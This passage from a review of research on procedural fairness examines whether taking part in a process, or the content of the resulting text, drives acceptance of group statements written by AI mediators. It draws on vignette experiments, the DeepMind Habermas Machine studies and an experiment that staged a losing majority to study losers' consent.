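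The outcome effects are also less well established than the procedural ones. In most of the vignettes, the proposal passed or failed at random. In six later comparisons, everyone received the same decision, so winners and losers already differed in their opinions and may have differed in other ways too.

### Fairer does not mean more acceptable

Werner and Marien (2022), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, view participation more favourably, although nine of their twelve experiments reuse the Swedish data. In their own three experiments, Dutch participants watched short cartoon films about a decision in their municipality. In one version, the mayor and councillors decided. In the other, 40 residents drawn by lot discussed the question, and the municipality carried out the plan that most of them preferred. The films covered a reception centre for 150 Syrian refugees, whether to pay for more police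 officers or more social workers, and which of the two to cut.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the residents' forum raised the perceived fairness of the decision by 0.09 on refugees, 0.24 on new spending and 0.07 on cuts. Getting the preferred decision raised it by 0.13, 0.04 and 0.09 respectively. Across all twelve experiments, the effect of participation ranged from 0.07 to 0.27 and the effect of getting the preferred decision from 0.04 to 0.38, so the two were roughly comparable.

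Werner and Marien's main argument is that participatory processes should be judged against the way representatives normally decide, rather than against an ideal in which citizens rate a procedure the same whether they win or lose. Participatory processes fall short of that ideal, but they do better in the comparison with representatives. In the experiment on new spending, people who lost under the forum thought the process was fairer than people who won under the council did.

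The two research teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they report effects on different outcomes. Among the 1,001 Swedes who read the vignette about the ban on begging, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.12 but acceptance by only 0.02. A developer who asks members whether an AI mediator treated them fairly could therefore see a real improvement in perceived fairness that has almost no effect on how many would accept the statement.

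Viewers of the Dutch films had not taken part in the forum and only learned that 40 other residents had. They still considered the procedure fairer, which suggests that outsiders may give a group's statement some credit because ordinary people deliberated over it.

Sveinung Arnesen's experiments fit the Swedish results on acceptance. In a conference abstract, *The Legitimacy of Collective Decisions*, he proposed varying whether people could influence a decision and whether they got the outcome they wanted, and he expected both to make the decision more legitimate. The published study, *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, reports two survey experiments on the general population. People who got the decision they wanted found it much more acceptable than people who did not, while influence generally made no difference. Arnesen sees this as support for "stealth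 democracy", the idea that most citizens would rather have little to do with making political decisions.

### Winners think the procedure was fair

Surveys have often found a strong link between believing that a procedure is fair and accepting its result. This link would appear even if procedures had no effect on acceptance. Suppose a council decides a hundred questions in the same way, and each time the residents who like the result are pleased with both the decision and the council, while those who dislike it are annoyed with both. A survey that pooled their answers would show that people who think the procedure is fair also accept the decision, and a reader might conclude that a fairer procedure would win over the rest.

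In the Swedish experiments, getting the preferred outcome raised perceived fairness in 25 of the 27 comparisons. The increase in the national sample was 0.26, about twice the increase from the referendum. In *S.I. 3 Effects on losers*, a supplement to another survey experiment, people who disliked the decision also gave lower fairness ratings, by 0.93 points from an average of 4.79.

Researchers can remove part of this problem by comparing people who had equally good outcomes. But acceptance may also influence perceived fairness directly. Someone who has accepted a decision may remember the procedure as fairer, and someone who intends to resist the decision has a motive to find fault with the procedure. Esaiasson and colleagues assume in their calculations that the influence runs only from fairness to acceptance, which they call "likely an oversimplification". If acceptance also affects perceived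 fairness, B is too large. Their estimate of the total effect of procedure does not depend on B, because it compares people randomly assigned to different procedures.

The fairness ratings of the American litigants in arbitration may have had the same bias. Even if perceived fairness did lead them to accept their awards, changing a court's procedure might still achieve little. The change would first have to alter how fair people think the court is, and in the Swedish data the link between procedure and perceived fairness was often weak.

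### Officials who listen without acting

*Voice is Sometimes Enough* (Ulbig, 2009) analyzed survey data, about two decades old, on 647 Americans who had contacted a public official and received a reply. The study did not experimentally vary how officials behaved. Respondents said how much influence people like them had over government decisions and how much attention they thought officials would pay to a complaint from them. Ulbig used the question about attention to measure voice. Since everyone in the sample had already contacted an official, this measure is closer to an expectation of being heard than to the opportunity to speak.

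People who reported influence, with or without voice, were more likely to be satisfied with the result of their contact than people who reported neither. Voice without influence made no reliable difference. Ulbig reports that her 2008 study found much the same for trust in government and satisfaction with policy.

The overall result does not show the difference between officials of the respondent's own race or ethnicity and other officials. Ulbig calculated the following probabilities that a typical respondent was satisfied.

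| | Neither | Voice without influence | Influence without voice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official of the same race or ethnicity | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Official of a different race or ethnicity | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

Ulbig's explanation is that people trust an official who resembles them, so they value that official's attention even when it changes nothing. The drop from 0.46 to 0.24 is uncertain, because only about 18 per cent of the contacts were with an official of a different race or ethnicity, and the coefficient behind the drop is not statistically significant. Influence is also associated with satisfaction in both rows, but this may be another case of winners judging the process by its result. For example, a resident whose council has just repaired her street has good reason to think that officials listen to her and that she has influence.

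The Scottish Parliament's petitions system comes closer to giving people a voice without control over the decision. Members of the public can submit petitions, and a committee discusses every admissible one, but the parliament decides what to do. In *The process is the reality* (2010), the political scientist Christopher Carman surveyed petitioners and found that their views of the process had far more influence on their trust in political institutions than their views of the outcome. In his earlier University of Glasgow review for the parliament's petitions committee, *Review of the Scottish Parliament's Public Petition system*, 82 per cent of respondents thought the system was easy to understand.

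Carman's result may not contradict the Swedish one, because he measured trust in institutions, which a person can keep while rejecting a particular decision. Esaiasson and colleagues suggest that fair procedures may build trust in the long run even if they do little for any single decision. Carman's petitioners had also chosen to petition, and probably few of them won. Bochel reports in *Process Matters*, a study of petitions systems in British legislatures, that the vast majority of petitioners do not get what they ask for. When nearly everyone loses, outcomes vary too little to explain much of the difference in trust, so process looks more important than it would if half the petitioners had succeeded.

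Bochel interviewed 33 elected members and clerks, several of whom believed that petitioners valued the hearing. One member of the Scottish Parliament said that petitioners often feel they have had a hearing "even if they don't get the outcome they want". These are the impressions of people who run or sit on the committees, and petitioners may be more polite to them than to a researcher. Natascha Engel chaired the committee that dealt with petitions from the British government's earlier e-petitions website. She told a parliamentary inquiry that people expected 100,000 signatures to bring a debate, a vote and an immediate change in the law, and she thought this false impression had been "quite damaging".

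### The member who loses

Average effects could hide a larger effect on people who lose. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review found many studies in which a fair process reduced the difference that the outcome made. As Brockner later summarised it, the pattern appears in people's support for decisions, for the people who make them and for institutions. A simple equation describes it:

acceptance = a + bO + cF + dOF

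O is 1 if the outcome is favourable and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 if the person thinks the process is fair and 0 otherwise. Believing the process is fair adds c to a loser's acceptance and c + d to a winner's. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's pattern means that d is negative, so this belief raises a loser's acceptance more than a winner's.

If the group statement keeps the voting age at 18 for every election, Ruth and the other supporter of voting at 16 lose, and the three opponents win. With invented values of a = 2, b = 3, c = 2 and d = −1.5 on a seven-point scale, the equation predicts that the winners rate the statement 5 if everyone thinks the process unfair and 5.5 if everyone thinks it fair. The losers' rating rises from 2 to 4. The group's average rises from 3.8 to 4.9, and the two losers account for nearly three-quarters of the increase.

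A compromise makes the effect of a fair process more even. If the statement recommends a trial in local elections, Ruth gets part of what she wanted and the opponents give something up. If O is one half for all five, a fair process adds 1.25 points to each rating. The equation therefore predicts that process affects ratings most among a minority that received nothing, and affects everyone's ratings more moderately when the statement is a compromise.

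But F depends on what Ruth thinks of the process, and losing may lower her opinion of it. In a survey experiment and a study of a real political decision, Esaiasson and his co-authors found that politicians gained acceptance by listening and explaining, as long as citizens believed the politicians had paid attention to their views. Listening and explaining worked better than following majority opinion. However, people who disliked the policy found it hard to believe that politicians had been responsive. Ruth may likewise read a statement that keeps the age at 18 and decide that the AI mediator ignored her, and then she would not get the benefit that the equation predicts for losers.

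The pattern may also reverse when people distrust the decision-maker. Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues report three studies in which people who trusted the authority reacted especially badly when both the process and the outcome were poor, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld would predict. People who distrusted the authority reacted especially well when both were good, so a fair process improved their reactions more when the outcome was also good. The researchers suggest that people respond most to treatment that differs from what they expected. If Ruth distrusts AI mediators and loses, a fair process may do little to reconcile her to the result.

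The political experiments give only limited support to the prediction for losers. Esaiasson and colleagues looked for an interaction between perceived fairness and outcome and found none. Only one of Werner and Marien's twelve experiments, the one with the national Swedish sample, showed a statistically significant difference between losers and winners. In that experiment, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.20 among losers and about 0.06 among winners. Many of the other experiments were small, but the three Dutch ones had about 760 to 915 participants each and showed little or no difference.

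The Swedish figure also gives a rough estimate of how much acceptance losers might gain. Multiplying their 0.20 by the 0.467 link between fairness and acceptance gives about 0.09, less than a quarter of the 0.42 from getting the preferred decision. This estimate is probably too high because it takes the link at face value and leaves out the referendum's small negative direct effect.

### Moral conviction and other strong preferences

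The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues argue that people with a strong moral conviction about an outcome care little whether the procedure was fair. In the Swedish equations, this would make D so large that B hardly matters. The claim extends Skitka and Houston's experiment on verdicts, in which a fair trial could not make a guilty verdict against an innocent person seem just. Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler have criticised the theory, so it is safer to assume that moral conviction weakens the effect of process than that it cancels it.

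Members of the same group can differ in whether they hold a moral conviction about a topic, so the topic alone does not determine whether an AI mediator can rely on a fair process. On voting at 16, for example, one opponent may doubt that teenagers know enough about politics, while Ruth may think it unjust to tax people who have no vote. Moral convictions are common on abortion, assisted dying and the death penalty, where many people think one answer is wrong whatever the majority decides. A question about parking charges or library opening hours will seldom provoke them, though a cut to a service that disabled residents depend on might.

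People also judge by the outcome when no great principle is at stake. In the two Swedish vignette comparisons about whether teachers may confiscate noisy mobile phones, getting the preferred decision raised acceptance by an average of 0.43, compared with 0.37 in the fourteen comparisons about religious symbols. The participants were mostly students, so a rule about phones may have mattered a lot to them. Esaiasson and colleagues also describe survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States in which Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist found that procedures made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them. A member may therefore reject a statement after a fair process simply because she cares about the question and the text gives her too little.

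## Experiments that change the AI's text and keep participation fixed

The decisions in the Swedish and Dutch experiments had only two possible outcomes, whereas a group statement can change by a single sentence, and a researcher can change it without telling the members. Researchers can therefore test the effect of content more cleanly by having everyone write a paragraph and rate the resulting statement, which does not always draw on what they wrote. Researchers at Google DeepMind published two such tests, in 2022 and 2024, using language models that are now several generations old.

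### Leaving a member's paragraph out

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, the 2022 paper on the Habermas Machine's predecessor, reports the earlier test. Everyone in a group of five wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. For some of the statements, the researchers gave the language model only three or four of the five opinions. They did not tell the members, whose instructions had said that the algorithm would combine everyone's opinions. A member whose opinion was left out therefore went through the same steps as the others and rated the same text.

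For each of these statements, Bakker and colleagues took the median agreement of the members whose paragraphs the model had used and subtracted the median agreement of the members left out. The average difference was 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Members also rated each statement's quality, which the instructions defined as being clear, coherent and well justified, regardless of whether they agreed with it. The difference in quality ratings was only 0.10 points (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.25). The effect on agreement was significantly larger than the effect on quality (p = 0.0036).

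The researchers wanted to rule out the possibility that their system succeeded only because a fluent, moderate and polite statement might please almost anyone in Britain, whatever the group had written. If so, the members left out would have agreed with the statement as much as the others did, because they read the same words. The quality ratings help address another possibility, that the members left out disliked the text in general. In that case they would probably have rated it lower on both quality and agreement. Instead they thought it was about as well written as the others did but agreed with it less, as people do with a competent statement of someone else's position.

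The logic is easier to see if a member's agreement is split into three parts:

agreement = G + P + F

G is the text's general appeal, P is whatever taking part adds, and F is how well the text fits her view. Members of the same group who rate the same statement share G, and they all took part in the same way, so subtraction leaves only the difference in fit:

(G + P + F included) − (G + P + F left out) = F included − F left out

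This is good evidence that content matters, provided that the members left out did not differ systematically from the rest. But P cancels out, so the difference would be 0.47 whether taking part added nothing to each rating or added two points. No other comparison in the study can recover P, because the researchers asked every rater for an opinion first. Beliefs about the algorithm, such as the misplaced trust that worried Cohen and Kugelberg in the letter MINT Lab summarised, also cancel out.

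A gap of 0.47 is about half a step on the scale, or half the distance from "somewhat agree" to "agree". In the Swedish vignette about begging, getting the preferred decision was worth about two and a half points. But removing one paragraph is a weak treatment. If the system drops Ruth's argument for voting at 16, it may still find the case for it in the other supporter's paragraph. In about half of the rounds, the whole group started on the same side, so one member's paragraph could largely replace another's. The gap is probably larger for a lone dissenter. The effect of using a current model is harder to guess. It might fit the text more closely to the paragraphs it receives, which would widen the gap, or it might anticipate objections from people whose paragraphs it has not received, which would narrow it.

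The term F covers both acknowledgement and accommodation, since a statement drafted without Ruth's paragraph may omit her remark about tax as well as the local trial. She could see her own paragraph on the screen and notice what was missing, so part of the 0.47 may be a reaction to feeling ignored. The steady quality ratings are weak evidence against this, since people who feel ignored tend to find fault generally, but participants may have followed the instruction to rate quality and agreement separately.

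The paper's other comparisons also changed the text while participation stayed the same. Members rated statements from the full system alongside statements from simpler ones, and groups preferred the full system to prompt-only models more than 70 per cent of the time. These results are less informative about fit, because the full system also received more "excellent" ratings for quality. Its statements may have been better written as well as better tailored, and Bakker and colleagues concede that "we do not know exactly why the statements are preferred". The researchers also tried choosing the candidate statement with the highest predicted agreement for the least satisfied member, instead of the highest average across members. This made no reliable difference to the ratings, perhaps because both rules tended to favour similar texts.

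If one member of five agrees 0.47 points less because the system dropped her paragraph, and the others' ratings stay the same, the group's average falls by less than a tenth of a point. The others may even agree slightly more with a text that no longer has to include her view. An organiser who watches only the average would be unlikely to notice the exclusion, and the member never sees a version that includes her paragraph. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews criticism of the Habermas Machine. It concludes that endorsement alone is not an adequate measure and that participants must be able to trace how a text represents their contributions, and the exclusion test supports this view.

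### Drafting with and without the critiques

Tessler and colleagues had the same people compare different texts, whereas Bakker and colleagues compared different people reading the same text. In Tessler and colleagues' three main cohorts (1,692 participants in 349 groups), members preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the first draft in 68, 64 and 66 per cent of final choices.

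The obvious explanation is that the critiques improved the text, but members had also done more work by the time they read the revision. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills found that people who went through an unpleasant initiation liked the group they joined more than people who got in easily. People seem to think better of something when they have put effort into it, which psychologists call effort justification. Ruth has read a draft, written down what is wrong with it and waited for a new version. She might prefer the new version only because of that effort, or because she read it last.

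To test this, the researchers recruited 245 more people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, then rated and ranked statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. Participants therefore saw both kinds of statement at the same stage of the session and after the same effort. They ranked the statements drafted with the critiques more favourably. The coefficient was 0.34 (standard error 0.12) after adjusting for length, which matters because participants tended to favour longer statements.

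Coefficients from models like this are normally in log-odds, where zero means no preference. If this one is, the odds of preferring the statement that used the critiques were e^0.34, or about 1.4 to 1, which is a probability of 58 per cent (95 per cent interval roughly 53 to 64).

The 58 per cent and the 64 to 68 per cent in the main cohorts aren't comparable enough to attribute the difference to effort. In the main cohorts, members made a final choice between two winning statements, and the percentages include any advantage from length. The 0.34 comes from rankings and excludes that advantage. It is safer to conclude that effort and order cannot explain the whole preference for revised statements, because a preference remains when both are equal.

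Tessler, Evans and colleagues later wrote that the revised statements received more approval even controlling for the time and effort participants had spent. This is correct about the difference between the two kinds of statement, but effort may also make people think better of whatever text they see at the end, including one that ignored their critiques. This would raise both sets of ratings equally, so the comparison could not detect it.

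The test is also narrower than the one from 2022. Both versions of the system had everyone's original paragraphs, so the test measures what a second round of input adds to the text. And a ranking shows only which statement a member prefers, so Ruth could rank the revision first while disagreeing with both statements.

As before, people may have liked the statements because they felt acknowledged. Suppose Ruth's critique asks for the local trial to last at least five years. A revision could adopt the five years, or it could only mention her request by adding "some of us would like a longer trial." Both revisions are drafted with the critiques, so the coefficient does not distinguish between them.

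### How far the text moved toward the minority

Tessler and colleagues also measured the texts themselves with a sentence encoder, a program that turns a passage into a list of 768 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they encoded one sentence in favour of the proposal and one against it, and drew a line between the two. A text's position score is where it falls along this line. As a check, they compared the scores of participants' paragraphs with the positions those participants had reported on a rating scale. The correlation was 0.64.

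They then treated each group statement as a mixture:

statement = w × minority position + (1 − w) × majority position

Here w is the weight a statement gives to the minority, where 0 is the majority's position and 1 is the minority's. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and w was also 0.29 in the first drafts. The critiques raised it to 0.36 in the revised statements, with a standard error of 0.03. This is probably because the first draft suits the majority, so the minority has more to object to and its critiques influence the revision more.

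This is evidence that the critiques changed the text, but not that the majority conceded anything. The encoder works on wording, so a sentence reporting that some members think young taxpayers deserve a vote could raise the score as much as a commitment to a local trial. The measure is also rough, since a correlation of 0.64 means that position scores account for about 41 per cent of the variation in people's own ratings. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call it imperfect because common ground often consists of a new way of framing the question. For example, the proposal in the compulsory voting session to raise turnout without compulsion has no obvious place on a line between yes and no.

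Although the text gave the minority more than its proportional weight, members' own opinions tended to move toward the majority. About 77 per cent of rounds in the main cohorts began with some disagreement. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. Dissenters may find it easier to join a majority whose statement has recognised their concerns, but the data do not show this. The data do count against the simpler explanation that people gave way after repeatedly reading the majority's view, because groups that saw a larger share of majority-leaning statements did not move further toward the majority.

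### Groups with no mediator and raters with no say

Members of an AI-mediated group also learn what the others think, which might bring them closer together whatever the group statement contains. Tessler and colleagues tested this with 372 people in 75 groups, who wrote opinions and then rated one another's, but never saw a group statement. The researchers measured how united each group was before and after the session, as the gap between the percentage who agreed with a proposal and the percentage who disagreed. The gap grew by between 6 and 9 percentage points in the three main cohorts, but did not change in the 75 groups without a mediator.

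So writing an opinion and reading other people's was not enough to produce convergence. This comparison isolates the effect of the text less well than the exclusion tests do, because the process also differed. The groups without a mediator could not write critiques, and nobody tried to draw their views together. The result also concerns changes of opinion, which can happen without a member endorsing anything. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where a human mediator's statement had beaten the AI's, so the effect may come from mediation in general.

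Surveys at the end of each round in the main cohorts included a question that measured fit more directly. In 66.6 per cent of cases, participants said that the final group opinion best expressed their current view, and in 33.3 per cent they chose their own original paragraph. In 60.3 per cent of cases, participants also said that their view had not changed. Because 66.6 and 60.3 add up to more than 100, participants in at least 27 per cent of cases must have preferred the group's text to their own even though their view was unchanged. This may simply reflect the quality of the writing, since participants had five minutes for their paragraphs and the AI wrote well. Some participants may also have given the text credit for speaking on behalf of the group.

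To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers randomly chose one participant in each of 75 groups to write group statements. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the AI's. Group members preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and endorsed it more strongly. The 155 people who judged the statements without having taken part in the discussions rated the AI's as clearer, more informative, more logical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ reliably on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

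These outside ratings narrow down why members endorsed the AI's statements more. People with no stake in the discussion also found the AI's statements clearer, so that advantage doesn't depend on having taken part. Better treatment of the minority is a less likely reason, because the outside raters did not find any. According to the article's one-page summary, external judges gave the AI's statements higher ratings for "perceived fairness". That fits the finding about the writer's own opinion better than the finding about fair summaries.

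Only the outside raters in the two studies judged a group statement without first having had a say. The researchers asked them about the qualities of the text but not whether they personally agreed with it. Their ratings therefore cannot serve as a baseline for the members' endorsement, and how much of that endorsement comes from taking part remains unmeasured.

### How well a statement captures a view

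Agreement is a loose measure of fit, because a person can agree with a statement that leaves out most of what she thinks. Later studies did not repeat the exclusion test, but some measured fit more strictly. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) asked people "how well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?" The seven possible answers ran from "very poorly" to "exceptionally", and most were favourable, so that people could distinguish a statement they broadly agreed with from one that matched their view in detail.

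Their system writes a small set of statements that represent different opinions in proportion to their support, rather than a single compromise. In the trial, it condensed the views of 100 US residents into five statements. A new sample of 100 residents rated the statements, and the researchers matched each statement to an equal-sized bloc of raters. Of these raters, 84 per cent said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one person felt less than "well" represented.

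This is the closest thing to endorsement from people who contributed nothing to the text, and it shows that a statement built entirely from other people's opinions can score very highly. It does not show how much contributing would have added, because Fish and colleagues did not compare the new sample with the original contributors. So many ratings were near the top of the scale that contributing could not have raised them much. Fish and colleagues' task was also easier than a mediator's, because five statements can contradict one another. An opponent of abortion can receive a statement that opponents would write, whereas Ruth and the people who disagree with her have to share one text.

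In a further test in the same study, the original 100 participants also rated five example statements that a language model, GPT-4o, had written without using their answers. The researchers then gave the model a participant's written views and her ratings of four of the statements, and asked it to predict her rating of the fifth. The average error was 0.93 points. When two people had rated the same statement differently, the model correctly predicted who had rated it higher 83.3 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. As in the exclusion analysis, the statement's general appeal cancels out because both people read the same one. A person's written views are thus a good guide to which texts she will say capture her view, even when she had no part in producing them.

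*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), a follow-up paper, uses a language model to score from 1 to 6 how fully a statement summarises a user's opinion and reasoning. The model isn't a participant, so its score contains no effect of taking part. However, the score measures how well two texts match, not whether anyone endorses the statement. The model is instructed to consider which parts of the opinion the statement doesn't touch on and which parts it contradicts. A polite mention of Ruth's argument about tax would touch on it without contradicting it, so acknowledgement could raise this score too.

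Even so, an independent check is useful, because people may overestimate how well something they helped make represents them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the United Kingdom to build AI agents that would express their preferences about household energy. Each participant filled in a survey, then spent about an hour correcting the agent's description of them and trying out the agent. Most came to think the agent represented them well. But when participants and agents separately answered questions about the same five scenarios, their answers only partly matched, and the agents' answers were more decisive and more alike than the participants' answers. Fell argues that participation can act as an "overtrust engine", building confidence in a system while hiding its errors.

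The sample is very small, and nobody in it received a ready-made agent, so the study cannot show that taking part caused the overconfidence. People may overrate descriptions they did not help create just as much. Few people have settled views on energy tariffs, so some of the mismatches may also come from participants changing their minds between the interview and the survey. If Fell is right, though, participation would still affect how group members rate a statement, even when they are asked only how well it captures their view.

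### Statements that cost nothing to accept

The statements in the DeepMind studies were not binding. This may affect how people respond to their content, because a text can include something each person wants as long as nobody has to carry it out.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, met this problem when AI agents negotiated policy statements on behalf of simulated people. In 1,000 deliberations, the simulated people were readily satisfied with the wording, and the agents always reached agreement at the earliest possible round. The researchers therefore changed the task. The agents now had to divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for the others. Simulated people are poor evidence of how real ones behave, but a budget has a clear advantage as a measure of accommodation. The similarity between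 what a person wanted and what the group decided is

100 − ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between the two budgets).

If Ruth wants to split the money between four priorities at 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the group decides on 25 per cent for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 percentage points, and the similarity is 80. Adding a sentence that acknowledges her reasons would not change that number.

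Anthis and colleagues then gave the budget task to 746 real participants and varied how they took part. People were more satisfied when they spoke in the discussion themselves than when an AI agent interviewed them and spoke on their behalf. How accurately they thought the agent had represented their opinions explained almost none of the difference.

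## Experiments that change how people take part

In the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues, each group settled on its own budget, so people who spoke for themselves may have gotten different results than people represented by an AI agent. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, avoided this problem by showing every participant a decision that went against them. They studied losers' consent, which is political scientists' term for people accepting a decision as legitimate even though their preferred option lost.

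### An interview, a display and a lost vote

The 181 participants lived in the United States and had at least a year of work experience. Ninety of them first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer. It asked aloud about their childhood, an important relationship and their job, then about their experience of low pay, discrimination and colleagues from abroad, and followed up on their answers. About a week later the researchers invited them back to vote, and recruited 91 people who had not done the interview.

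Everyone voted on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring decisions to combat inequality, and strongly favouring domestic over foreign applicants. They also wrote down their reasons, so even people who were not interviewed had a modest form of voice.

About half the interviewed participants and half the new ones then explored a display of the people the AI had interviewed. Each person appeared as a figure on a chart. The figure's horizontal position showed the person's support for the proposal, as predicted by a language model from the interview, and its height showed how relevant the person's experiences were to the subject. Participants had to open three profiles, one each from people with low, medium and high predicted support. Each profile contained a short biography, interview excerpts and recordings of the person's voice. Interviewed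 participants could also open their own profile.

Finally, everyone read that the majority had gone the other way. This happened on all three proposals, whatever the participant had voted for.

Fulay and colleagues estimated the effects with a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ × interview + β₂ × display + β₃ × interview × display + controls

Here "interview" is 1 for people who had the interview and 0 for everyone else, and "display" is coded the same way. The controls include age, income, politics and initial views on the proposals. β₁ is the effect of the interview on people who did not see the display, and β₂ is the effect of the display on people who had no interview. For interviewed people, the effect of the display is β₂ + β₃. The table shows the summed coefficients for each group, which give its difference in standard deviations from people who had neither.

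| | Interview only | Display only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Trust in the process | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Understanding of the decisions | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Willingness to abide by the decisions | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Support for the proposals | −0.04 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The 45-minute interview made people feel more heard but had no significant effect on trust, understanding or most of the other measures. The display of other people's reasons had large effects on trust and understanding. It also raised respect for the other participants and the belief that they held their views for sensible reasons, both by 0.58. These results fit poorly with the simplest version of the process explanation, in which people accept a decision because someone asked for their view and listened.

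The answers to individual questions suggest why. Interviewed people scored about two points higher on "I felt heard during this process", on what was probably a seven-point scale. Their ratings of whether their input was valuable were not reliably higher, and the interview made no difference to whether they saw their opinions reflected in the proposals. They seem to have felt that the interviewer listened, but not that this had affected anything. Among people without an interview, the display raised ratings of how valuable their input was by about a point but hardly changed whether they felt heard. One of them later said that "my vote counted just as much as everyone else". Fulay and colleagues averaged these questions into a single score for feeling heard, but the answers were only loosely related (the scale's reliability was 0.55, where researchers usually look for at least 0.7), so the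 separate answers are more informative.

The estimates for the interview are also less secure than those for the display. The researchers invited interviewed people back but recruited the others afresh, so the interviewed group consisted of people willing to return after a long first session. Interviewed people reported learning more about the other participants, by 0.29, although the interviewer had told them nothing about anyone else. Fulay and colleagues think reflecting on one's own beliefs may feel like learning. People who enjoyed the interview may also have rated everything a little more generously. The lack of an effect on trust is uncertain, since the 90 per cent interval runs from −0.11 to 0.50.

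### Trust without agreement

The researchers asked about the proposals before and after the session, so they could check whether people trusted the process more because the profiles had persuaded them that the majority was right. The display changed support for the proposals by 0.10 (90 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.28), which is too little to distinguish from zero, and it did not make people reliably less certain of their views. Viewers reported that their beliefs had changed, by 0.32, but their answers before and after the session do not show this change. One viewer said in a follow-up interview that a person's background explained the view, "but I still disagree".

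This makes the experiment unusually good evidence that a process can raise trust by itself. Everyone lost, few people changed their minds, and those who saw the display still trusted the process more. But the standard of comparison was low. People with neither the interview nor the display were told only that they had lost, not who else had voted or why, and in follow-up interviews some doubted that there were any other participants. A short written explanation might have produced much of the display's effect. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the recordings, the chart, and the time people spent exploring.

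The evidence on acceptance is weaker than the evidence on trust. Fulay and colleagues report 90 per cent intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95 per cent intervals. The display's effect on willingness to abide by the decisions was 0.34, with a 90 per cent interval of 0.04 to 0.64. The 95 per cent interval would be roughly −0.02 to 0.70, which includes zero. Among people without an interview, the display raised agreement with "I trust the legitimacy of the votes" by about one and a half points, but raised agreement that they would adhere to decisions they disagreed with, the question closest to losers' consent, by only 0.14 points. In the earlier Swedish experiments on referendums, perceived fairness also rose clearly while acceptance rose very little.

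### Why the interview may have weakened the display

The display raised trust by 0.71 among people who had not been interviewed, but by only 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53) among those who had. Fulay and colleagues guess that interviewed people felt more invested in the process and so reacted more negatively when the decisions went against them. This would resemble Folger's frustration effect, in which having a say makes a bad outcome harder to bear.

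The table gives a reason to doubt that investment alone makes defeat more painful. Interviewed people who did not see the display had also lost, but they trusted the process slightly more than people who had neither the interview nor the display. If investment alone were responsible, their trust should have been lower. The investment account would have to add that defeat hurts more when people can see it on a chart. This is possible, because interviewed people saw their own figure among the others and could read their own stories in a profile that had apparently changed nothing. Some of them doubted that anyone had opened the profile.

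Other explanations also fit. The interview and the display may partly replace each other, since both led people to say they had learned about the topics, and their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Interviewed people could also catch the system's mistakes. The language model put about 18 per cent of people on the wrong side of a proposal, and an interviewed person who found her own figure there had good reason to distrust the chart. To test the investment account directly, researchers would have to let some people win. If the account is right, interviewed winners should trust the process more than other winners do, and interviewed losers should trust it less than other losers do.

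The interaction may also be partly due to chance. The four groups had between 42 and 48 members, and an interaction compares two differences between such groups, so it is much harder to estimate than a single difference. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1.03 to −0.03. Fulay and colleagues estimated the interaction for 18 measures, and with that many, about one result this strong would be expected even if there were no interaction. The interaction for self-reported learning about the topics was stronger (−0.72, p = 0.01), and most of the others were also negative. However, the same people answered all the questions, so these results are not independent evidence.

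### A majority made to order

To make every participant lose, the researchers had to show each one a crowd that matched the announced decision. If Ruth had taken part in such an experiment on the voting age, she would have seen a crowd that mostly opposed voting at 16, while an opponent would have seen one that mostly favoured it. Each would have read that her own side had lost.

The researchers did not alter anyone's predicted support, because a profile that contradicted its place on the chart would have made people suspicious. They changed who appeared. For each of the n interviewed people, with predicted support sᵢ, they calculated a weight wᵢ that determined how likely that person was to be in the crowd. The weights had to add up to 1 and produce a chosen average level of support:

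minimise Σ(wᵢ − 1/n)², subject to Σwᵢ = 1, Σwᵢsᵢ = target and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1

The target average was 75 for someone who opposed the proposal and 25 for someone who supported it. The first expression keeps the weights as equal as possible, because otherwise everyone in the crowd might have held the same opinion. For example, if three invented people have support of 20, 50 and 80, equal weights give an average of 50. To get an average of 65, the weights become about 0.08, 0.33 and 0.58, so the strongest supporter is seven times as likely to appear as the strongest opponent.

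The interviewed people's opinions were too lopsided for the researchers to reach their targets, but each crowd's average was still on the required side of 50. Average support for the $30 minimum wage was 41 in the crowd for its supporters and 63 in the crowd for its opponents.

The display raised trust in the legitimacy of votes that had decided nothing. The researchers staged the votes to keep the outcome fixed, not to test whether people could detect the staging. But the result shows that ratings of legitimacy can rise substantially even when the decision is not legitimate. Participants could judge only what they saw, which was a plausible majority with believable reasons.

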